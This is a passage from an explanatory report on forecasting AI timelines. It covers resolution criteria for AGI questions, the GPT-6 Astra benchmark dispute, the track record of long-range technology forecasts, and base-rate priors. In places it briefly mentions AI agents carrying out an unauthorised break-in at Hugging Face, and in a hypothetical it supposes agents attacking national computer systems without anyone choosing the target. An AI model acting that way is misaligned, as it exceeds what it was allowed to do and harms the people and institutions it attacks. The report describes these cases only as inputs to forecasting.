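These tests are precise, but some of their conditions have little to do with general intelligence. The system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Most models have probably seen more, because companies now train them on so much of the internet, so a strict judge could reject a system even if it does research mathematics. But a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to settle the question without a demonstration. The resolution date is the day when someone first publicly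 describes the system and its capabilities, even if the judges decide much later, so forecasters could be predicting an event that has already happened.

The companion question is harder. It requires an AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to unmask it, show expert knowledge in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a model car with robotic hands. Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete criteria tend to produce earlier forecasts, because a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad concept. That is true of most of these tests, but the model car could push the date later, because an AI system could be running a bank and still be unable to assemble the car.

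The AI Futures Model, which a later section examines, uses milestones based on what a company would be willing to lose.

| Milestone | What would settle it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four fairly short tests | Whether it can do long projects or holds any authority |
| First general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including robotic assembly | Powerful software without robotic skill |
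| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding | Actors whose power has nothing to do with code |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Actors outside AI research, and whether the researchers control anything |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) makes the Superhuman AI Researcher the main target of its forecasts. This milestone measures how useful AI is in a whole job, which a set of short tests can't do. But it describes a choice that no company faces, so outsiders can't observe what a company would choose. The closest thing to a measurement is OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would give up to keep their agents, which relies on employees guessing how they would manage without the agents.

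The break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted towards resolving any of these four questions. The agents that carried it out made choices and forced two companies to respond, but an unauthorised attack is not a Turing test and does not show that a company could do without its engineers.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9 percent. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, confirmed that score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but also reported a second one, 62.7 percent.

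The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the setting that ARC Prize lists as no reasoning effort.

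Suppose someone had asked in April 2026 whether any AI would score at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. In September, the answer would have been Yes with one harness and No with the other. TNW points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the previous model's 7.8 percent, although the lower score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's higher score is legitimate, since any developer can use the same features. It may even be more relevant to forecasting when AI systems will become consequential actors, because people who deploy agents will give them the best software available.

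The larger dispute was about what either score meant. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned when it released the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. It did credit Astra with using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. That is strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games efficiently, but it doesn't show whether Astra could manage a department for a year.

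People who say AGI has arrived and people who deny it have both used the term loosely. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, recounts how Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and how the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester also criticises Marcus for relying on requirements that in some cases sound more like superintelligence. A test score could have settled the dispute only if both sides had agreed beforehand on what it would mean.

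A question about what a company will announce can also be hard to settle. Struct reproduces a Polymarket question that resolves Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. Brockman is certainly a representative, but a personal belief may not count as an announcement. In a report that Siegler quotes, reporters asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The rule should have specified whether an executive's opinion counts.

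### Three questions and their loopholes

The draft questions below cover economic, political and strategic roles. Their thresholds are examples, and each draft has faults that a hostile reader could exploit.

> Will AI systems choose the supplier and commit the money for at least 20 percent of purchases, by value, at ten or more S&P 500 companies in any financial year ending between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030? A purchase counts if no employee approved it individually. The answer will be based on the companies' annual reports published by 30 June 2031. If the index ends, the 500 most valuable companies listed in the United States will replace it. Three accountants, named by the author before forecasting opens, will decide unclear cases by majority vote.

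The worst problem is that companies don't normally report who or what chose their suppliers, so the question might resolve No only because they didn't disclose this. A confidential survey of purchasing managers would be better, but it would have to cover nearly the whole index. If exactly ten of the 500 companies had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about one time in ten.

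A program that reorders paper whenever stocks run low would also count, although it fails the test of choice. The question should therefore require the system to compare suppliers by a method that nobody fully specified in advance. But if a company employed someone to click "approve" on 2,000 orders a day, none of those orders would count. The author could include purchases where employees rejected fewer than 1 percent of the system's proposals, but this might also include purchases that employees reviewed carefully and agreed with.

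> By 31 December 2032, will the national government of any G20 country use an AI system to divide at least $1 billion of public money among applicants within one year, without an official approving each award? Government accounts and official gazettes published by 31 December 2033 settle the question. If the G20 changes or disbands, its members on 1 January 2027 still count. If a government stops publishing accounts, a report by its national auditor can replace them. A retired judge, a public auditor and a computer scientist, whom the author names in advance, decide unclear cases by majority vote.

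On a literal reading, this may already have happened, because governments use software to calculate pensions and tax credits. The question's author has to exclude awards that an applicant could work out from a published formula. The word "country" is also ambiguous, because the G20 includes the European Union, which distributes large grants but isn't a country. A list of eligible governments would fix that.

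The money requirement prevents a government from settling the question by giving a chatbot a ministerial title. But the draft question would not count a case where a minister follows an AI system's advice on every important decision and signs each one personally. Questions about formal authority cannot detect this kind of influence, so a forecaster who cares about it needs a second question, perhaps based on interviews with officials.

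> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2032, will AI agents attack computer systems in a country that is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, without any person having chosen the target? The answer is yes only if that country's government also publicly blames the agents and, within 90 days of doing so, imposes sanctions, expels diplomats or raises its military alert level. Official statements published by 31 December 2033 settle the question, and archived copies count if the originals disappear. The author names two computer-security investigators and a former diplomat in advance, and they decide unclear cases by majority vote.

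Governments have strong reasons to misrepresent such an attack. The attacker might blame runaway agents to avoid responsibility, and the victim might accept that story to avoid a war or reject it to justify retaliation. The panel should therefore require technical evidence from investigators outside both governments. This makes a false Yes less likely, but because the evidence may be secret, it also makes a false No more likely.

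The condition "without any person having chosen the target" is too broad. An officer could order agents to disrupt an enemy's ports and let them pick which one, and the question would count this as the agents' own attack. It would be better to require that nobody had authorised any attack on that country. There should also be enough time between the attack and the final deadline for early mistakes to be corrected. Hugging Face's first account of its break-in was wrong about the number of attackers, so a question about that number could have resolved wrongly if it had closed too soon.

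### Precise proxies and panels of judges

Each repair makes these questions easier to settle but moves them slightly further from "AI becomes a consequential actor". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday* notes that traders can predict an event correctly and still lose because of the fine print. Similarly, a forecaster can predict the proxy well and still be wrong about AI becoming a consequential actor.

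One remedy is to estimate the connection between the two. Let $X$ be a Yes on the question and $A$ the existence of a consequential actor by the same date:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid X)\,P(X) + P(A \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the purchasing question a 40 percent chance of resolving Yes. She thinks an actor would exist in 70 percent of the cases where the question resolves Yes and in 10 percent of the cases where it resolves No. Her probability of an actor is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 34 percent. Only the 40 percent can be scored, but if she writes down the other two numbers, readers can see where they disagree with her.

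Manifold's small play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* similarly asks whether the system that eventually settles the Metaculus question about the first general AI will fall short of what the market's author considers AGI. It stood at 76 percent, though so few people traded that the number means little. The same question is useful to ask about any proxy.

Proxies also become less reliable when developers optimize for them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, accuse companies of rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. A forecaster can reduce this problem by using private tests or outcomes that are hard to fake, such as purchases.

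The other remedy is to keep a vaguer question and let people judge it. Marcus explains that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have a bet on whether AI will be able to perform at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. Brundage will donate $20,000 if AI falls short, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if it succeeds. If Brundage cared only about the money, he would need to put the chance of success at about 91 percent or higher for the bet to be worthwhile.

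Judges can reject a publicity stunt that meets the letter of a rule and recognise an achievement whose form nobody foresaw. But forecasters must then predict the judges' decisions as well as the event. A majority vote reduces mistakes less than it would if judges erred independently. If three independent judges each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Real judges read the same news and may share the same prejudices, so their mistakes will often coincide.

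The early Metaculus question left disputed cases to its author and two experts of his choosing, which gave him a great deal of influence over the result. An author should name the judges and their replacements before anyone forecasts, exclude people with money at stake, and include some who disagree about AI. The author can also test the wording by asking the judges to rule separately on ten invented cases, such as the employee who approves 2,000 orders a day. If they split on four of the ten, the question needs more work.

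## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Once a question is clear, the forecaster has to decide how widely to spread her probability across possible years. She has no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from, but researchers have scored many old forecasts about other technologies. Reported success rates for forecasts made more than ten years ahead range from 14 percent to over 70 percent. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose the forecasts and what they counted as success.

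### One hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked the list with a panel of eight experts. According to Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each expert independently rated the predictions on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45 percent of the predictions met that standard.

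The panel gave its highest ratings to predictions of cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. The four worst predictions were two about human hibernation, one about cheap missile defence and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and power generation.

About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with at most 50 percent in any other field. Albright suggests that steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may have made computing easier to predict. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results. The samples are also small, since the 100 predictions cover nine fields, an average of about eleven per field.

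Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser supports a literal reading of this by pointing to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds of up to five to one. Those odds correspond to a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the predictions on the main list were even likelier. Someone who gives every prediction a 90 percent chance and is right 45 percent of the time gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent to everything.

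### Forecasts with dates attached

A panel that asks only whether something had happened by 2000 can't measure how far off the forecast dates were. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports, in a review of earlier studies, that about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did.

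Muehlhauser then commissioned Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to study longer forecasts in more fields. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. About 35 percent of those succeeded under the same 30 percent rule.

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no decline in the success rate at longer horizons. The rate was 34 percent for forecasts of ten years, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 36 percent for longer ones. But the window for counting a forecast as successful widens with the horizon, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a 30-year forecast. The similar success rates therefore suggest that the typical error in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

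The main methods had quite different success rates:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without a formula | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table's comparison of methods is also partly a comparison of a few documents that addressed different questions. Nearly all the expert opinions came from a single 1964 RAND report, and all the trends without a formula came from one NASA report, so the table does not establish that measured trends are three times as reliable as experts. The RAND report also contains some of the vaguest forecasts, including several that seem to have already come true when they were made. For example, it predicted a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

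Mullins also claims, mistakenly, that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21 percent of the time on her assumptions. She tested whether any method was clearly worse than guessing, and failing to find that a method is worse doesn't show that it is better. In the sample used for this test, expert opinion scored 17 percent, slightly below the rate for guessing.

Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this finding needs a similar warning. An error in years can be measured only if the event has a date, as it did for 236 of the 423 forecasts in her final sample. The calculation leaves out the other 187, many of which presumably predicted things that never happened and were therefore the most over-optimistic. Using this result to argue that AI forecasts have no bias towards early dates ignores those failures.

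Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The follow-up doesn't support the claim about experts. The predicted event had a date of occurrence for only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts that extrapolated measured trends.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists made 637 assessments of the statements, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as quite high by several measures, though it differed greatly between technologies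 for handling information and technologies for physical effects.

Their standard of success explains much of this. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it even experimentally. Most of the assessors rated the prediction of an unmanned ground vehicle that scouts for the enemy as entirely true, and one prototype that passed its tests would have been enough. Kott and Perconti scored capability rather than deployment because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment, and they wanted to measure technical progress separately from politics.

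Kott and Perconti also discarded statements too vague to judge, which probably removed some of the weaker forecasts. The study was finished in 2018, so the assessors had to judge technology for 2020 slightly early. Like Albright and Mullins, Kott and Perconti started from a list of predictions, so they couldn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Their conclusion that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide long-term research spending is still reasonable, because a research manager mainly needs to know what will be feasible in 25 years. The result is little help in predicting when armies will rely on a technology.

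### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), written after the Mullins study came in, Muehlhauser concludes that one can learn little of value from such exercises. He gives seven reasons:

- Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
- Some precise forecasts are impossible to check, because the data are secret, unreliable or missing.
- Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were.
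- There is usually no simple baseline, such as a poll or a straight-line extrapolation, to show how hard the questions were.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.
- Very few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others, since nobody assigned the methods at random.
- Past exercises may be too unlike the forecasts that people want to make now.

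One of his vague examples is a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might qualify, or a program that can only pass IQ tests, and no judge could say what the forecasters had in mind. Even a clear forecast can pass or fail depending on the scoring rule. One of his precise examples is a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around five years later, so the forecast was wrong as stated. It would still count as a success under the rule that Fye and Mullins used, which allows an error of 30 percent of the forecast's 28-year horizon, or more than eight years.

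The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem. In a study that Kott and Perconti describe, researchers in 1981 predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would happen over the next 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72 percent. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 5 percent of the time, so this is only modest evidence of skill. Most of Kahn and Wiener's predictions can't be tested even this way, because there is no way to know how likely an informed person in 1967 would have thought them.

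Muehlhauser's argument implies that the old forecasting record proves neither that long-range forecasting works nor that it fails.

### Twenty-five-year judgments on nuclear weapons and borders

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids several of these problems because its forecasters gave numerical probabilities in answer to fairly precise questions. It covers politics rather than technology, but it is some of the best evidence available on what people can foresee over 25 years.

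In 1988 and again in 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a group of forecasters how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. Its last column shows roughly what someone would have scored by knowing in advance how often such events would happen and using that frequency as every forecast.

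| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Overall frequency every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it clearly better than other forecasters did, and not by predicting it for every country. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Special knowledge made no significant difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead.

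The evidence is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers say they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of being right. The results refute the claim that nobody can predict anything 25 years ahead, but they can't show how common such skill is.

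The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has a constant 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 percent. Most people who gave 10 percent or more for the first five years gave less for longer periods than a constant risk implies. Constant risk may be the wrong assumption for AI, but a forecaster should at least notice when her probability for 2050 is barely higher than for 2030.

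Tetlock and colleagues warn that a single run of history can't show which group of forecasters better estimated the chance of a rare disaster. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a nuclear war within ten years a 5 percent chance on average, and the others gave it 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had.

### How errors in a trend grow

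Forecasts of a measured quantity are the easiest to study because researchers can repeat them thousands of times on old data. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals.

In their model, the cost of a technology changes by a certain average percentage each year, plus a random shock. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ the average yearly change and $n_t$ the shock, whose typical size (its standard deviation) is $K$:

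$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

A shock in one year shifts the cost in every later year, so errors accumulate. The forecaster estimates $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends the line $\tau$ years ahead. In the simplest version of the model, the standard deviation of her error is about

$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it is larger than the first when $\tau$ exceeds $m$. In a 20-year forecast based on eight years of data, error in the estimated slope therefore adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

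Real costs have good and bad runs, in which one fast year tends to follow another, and this makes the errors larger. Farmer and Lafond describe the runs with a number $\theta$. If $H$ stands for the quantity under the root above, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the standard deviation becomes

$$K\sqrt{\frac{A}{1+\theta^2}}, \qquad \text{where } A = (1+\theta)^2 H - 2\theta\left(1 + \frac{H}{m}\right)$$

The paper's example is the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The estimates from 33 yearly changes are $\mu = -0.10$ and $K = 0.15$, and $\theta$ is set to 0.63. The year 2030 is 17 years ahead, so $\tau$ is 17 and $H$ is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8. $A$ is then about 66.2, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √(66.2/1.397), or about 1.03. The expected change in the logarithm of the price is −0.10 × 17 = −1.7, which gives a median price of 0.82 × $e^{-1.7}$, or $0.15. For the 2030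 price to exceed the 2013 price, the logarithm would have to be more than 1.7 above the forecast. That is about 1.65 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 5 percent.

The same formula gives these ranges in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median price per watt | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

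Choosing a price threshold turns this into a forecast of dates. The chance that the price would be below $0.30 was about 14 percent for 2018, 50 percent for 2023 and 80 percent for 2033. So even with 33 years of data on a fairly regular trend, the middle two-thirds of the probability for when the price would fall below $0.30 covers about 15 years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from many past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five most recent yearly changes for each. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, though at the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast.

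Two of Farmer and Lafond's choices are reasons for caution. They chose the value 0.63 because it matched the errors they observed, whereas averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25. They also began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies to remove, so her errors would have been larger.

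The study also found less regular trends in technologies that improve faster. Transistor costs fell far more quickly than solar module costs, but they also varied more from year to year. Forecasters shouldn't assume that a very steep trend in AI is dependable because it is steep.

### Two readings of the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is optimistic about long-range forecasting in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He looked at predictions by three science-fiction writers, mostly made 30 to 50 years or more ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Arthur C. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive. Robert Heinlein got about 35 percent right. Karnofsky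 thinks it is unfair to judge today's AI forecasts by these results, because today's forecasts involve much more work and more weighing of different arguments.

The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed futurists' past predictions to learn which forecasting methods work. To avoid choosing the forecasters himself, he took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum summary whose writer had not finished reading Luu's essay, he concluded that their record is quite bad overall and that this counts against current efforts to plan for the distant future using long-range predictions.

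The two men looked at different people, but they also disagree about how to grade predictions. Graders must decide whether a half-right prediction counts, and a generous grader can easily double a futurist's score. Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions and reported that 78 percent were exactly right and 3 percent were wrong. Scores from independent graders who set their rules before reading the predictions would be much more convincing.

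Karnofsky has a good point about the content of forecasts. A prediction as specific as Asimov's reading screen is unlikely to come true by luck, so a person who makes many of them and gets half right must know something. But a planner also needs to know which half to believe, and futurists have rarely been able to say. Kahn and Wiener, for example, thought nearly all of their list would come true. Luu's pessimism seems justified here. Karnofsky is probably right that people now work harder on their forecasts, but effort alone didn't make the RAND and Hudson Institute researchers of the 1960s reliable, even though they were professionals with large staffs.

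### Which kinds of claim have held up

Forecasts of quantities with a steady trend have the best record. In Mullins's study, extrapolating measured trends was the most successful of the methods with larger samples, although about half of the extrapolations still missed their time windows. Population forecasts did relatively well, and Farmer and Lafond could estimate in advance how large their errors would be.

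Predictions that something will become technically possible are the next most accurate, at least when the deadline is generous. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, reports the impression that futurists judged feasibility far better than their educated contemporaries but were often too optimistic about dates.

Forecasts of how people will use a technology are weaker. Kahn and Wiener predicted that nuclear explosives would be used in mining, and the prediction failed even though the explosives already existed. Adoption dates are also hard to forecast, with a possible exception. Kott and Perconti cite a series of forecasts of when technologies would reach 30 percent adoption in industrial countries, with average errors of one to three years at a ten-year horizon. That would be remarkably accurate, but the assessments of these forecasts apparently relied on experts'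 opinions of how far adoption had gone.

Forecasts of social and economic effects have the poorest record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specific expertise made no difference. In Mullins's study, only 17 of 91 economic forecasts succeeded, the lowest rate of any field. A forecast of when AI will become a consequential actor depends partly on AI's uses and effects, so it is prone to the same errors even if it starts from a good trend.

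These results give a rough idea of how wide a forecast's range should be. Suppose someone in late 2026 expects AI systems to run purchasing at most large firms by about 2036. The 30 percent rule gives a window from 2033 to 2039. If her forecast is about as good as those in Mullins's sample, the event has roughly a one in three chance of falling inside that window. A range with a 50 percent chance of containing the event should therefore be wider than six years, and she should also leave some probability for the event never happening.

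## Starting from historical base rates

A forecaster who knows her range should be wide still has to decide where to put it. Before she looks at what AI systems can do, she can ask how often comparable things have happened. Forecasters call this frequency a base rate, and the set of comparable cases a reference class. To estimate the chance that a house burns down next year, she would count fires among similar houses. AGI research has gone on for 70 years with, most people would say, no successes. Dividing zero by 70 would wrongly put the annual chance of success at zero.

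### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies Laplace's method to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance $x$ of success. Laplace assumed that, before the first trial, every value of $x$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-x)^n$, so after $n$ failures each value of $x$ gets a weight proportional to that. The average of $x$ under these weights is the chance of success in the next trial:

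$$\frac{\int_0^1 x(1-x)^n\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dx} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Historians usually date the field of AI to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If each year since then without AGI counts as a failure, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance of success in 2027. The chance of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or about 12 percent.

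Starting from 1956, this rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should have believed. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, and would be 99 percent with monthly trials. The unit hardly affects the current forecast (monthly trials give 12.5 percent for the next ten years), but the excessive optimism at the start still inflates it.

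### Davidson's version

Davidson replaces Laplace's 1/2 with $p$, the chance that a sensible person would have given the first trial. In the simplest version, choosing a smaller $p$ has the same effect as adding $1/p - 2$ imaginary failures before the research began. Adding them to $n$ in Laplace's formula gives the chance of success in the next trial:

$$\frac{1}{n + 1/p}$$

The same cancellation as before gives the chance of at least one success in the next $k$ trials:

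$$\frac{k}{n + k + 1/p - 1}$$

Davidson's preferred value for the chance of AGI in the first year of trying is 1/300, which implies that in 1956 AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6 percent.

With this $p$, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. This weakens the common argument that AGI can't be near because AI researchers have been failing for decades. Someone who gives AGI less than a 1 percent chance by 2036 for that reason alone must have expected from the start that it would take about a thousand years.

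The forecaster has to make several other choices, but with $p$ at 1/300 they matter less:

- **When to start counting.** Starting in 2000, roughly when as much computing power as a human brain has first became affordable, gives 3.0 percent. One could also argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC. Davidson gives ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly, and finds that the period before 1956 was worth between 139 and 220 modern years. That lowers the answer to between 1.7 and 1.9 percent.
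- **How quickly to learn from failure.** Davidson also considers a version in which each failure counts double. It gives 2.2 percent.
- **Whether AGI is possible.** The formula assumes that enough trials will eventually succeed. If the forecaster initially gives "never" a 20 percent chance, 70 failures raise that to 24 percent, and the ten-year chance falls to 2.0 percent.

The choice of $p$ matters more. Davidson's preferred range, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives answers from 0.9 to 5.6 percent.

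### Counting effort instead of years

AI research is arguably more likely to succeed in a year when thousands of people work on it than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also counts each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial. He takes 4.3 percent a year as normal growth for a research field, and about 11 percent for AI, based on the number of published papers. A year of 11 percent growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1 percent increases as a year of normal growth, so it counts as about 2.5 ordinary years.

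He does the same with the computing power used to train the largest AI system. By one of his estimates, doubling all past research helps about as much as doubling computing power five times. Total research normally doubles about every 16.5 years, so each doubling of computing power counts as about 3.3 years of normal research growth. His figures imply roughly 59 doublings of computing power between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3.

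The table applies these conversions to the ten years after 2026, with $p = 1/300$. The growth rates for computing power since 2020 are assumptions, chosen to show how much the results depend on them.

| What counts as a trial | Ordinary years so far | Ordinary years in the next ten | Chance of AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Research growing 11% a year | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
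| Computing power doubling yearly since 2020 | 213 | 33 | 6.0% |
| Computing power doubling every six months since 2020 | 233 | 66 | 11% |

Fast research growth has a limited effect on the forecast if growth was equally fast in the past, because it adds past failures as well as future chances. No steady growth rate can raise the ten-year figure above 12.5 percent, but acceleration can. The figure in the last row is much higher because it is based on twice as many trials in the next decade as in the average decade since 1956.

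Davidson averaged many such versions and gave AGI about an 8 percent chance by the end of 2036, with low and high estimates of 1 and 18 percent. He calculated that the 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. These are chances that the capability will exist, and firms may take years to use it.

### Which past cases are comparable

The value of $p$ comes from reference classes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of Davidson's work, calls them one of the most important parts of that work. Three of the candidate classes differ widely.

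One reference class is ambitious goals that a serious scientific field has tried to reach. Davidson lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, he considers two assumptions. The optimistic one is that AGI had a 50 percent chance within 50 years of work. The conservative one is that it had a 25 percent chance within 100 years, which gives the 1/300 used above.

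Another reference class is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes that there have been two with effects comparable to AGI's, and that such events are more likely in years when technology advances faster. Since AGI would be only one such technology, its probability can't exceed that of the whole class, which gives an upper limit for $p$ of about 1/130. He admits that the number of comparable cases may be zero.

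The remaining reference class is jumps in the world economy's growth rate. Hanson divides economic history into long periods of fairly steady growth, based on foraging, farming and industry. By his estimates, output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and the economy grew roughly a hundred times faster in each new period than in the one before. He takes this as weak evidence that another jump could come within about a century, and AI is an obvious candidate for its cause.

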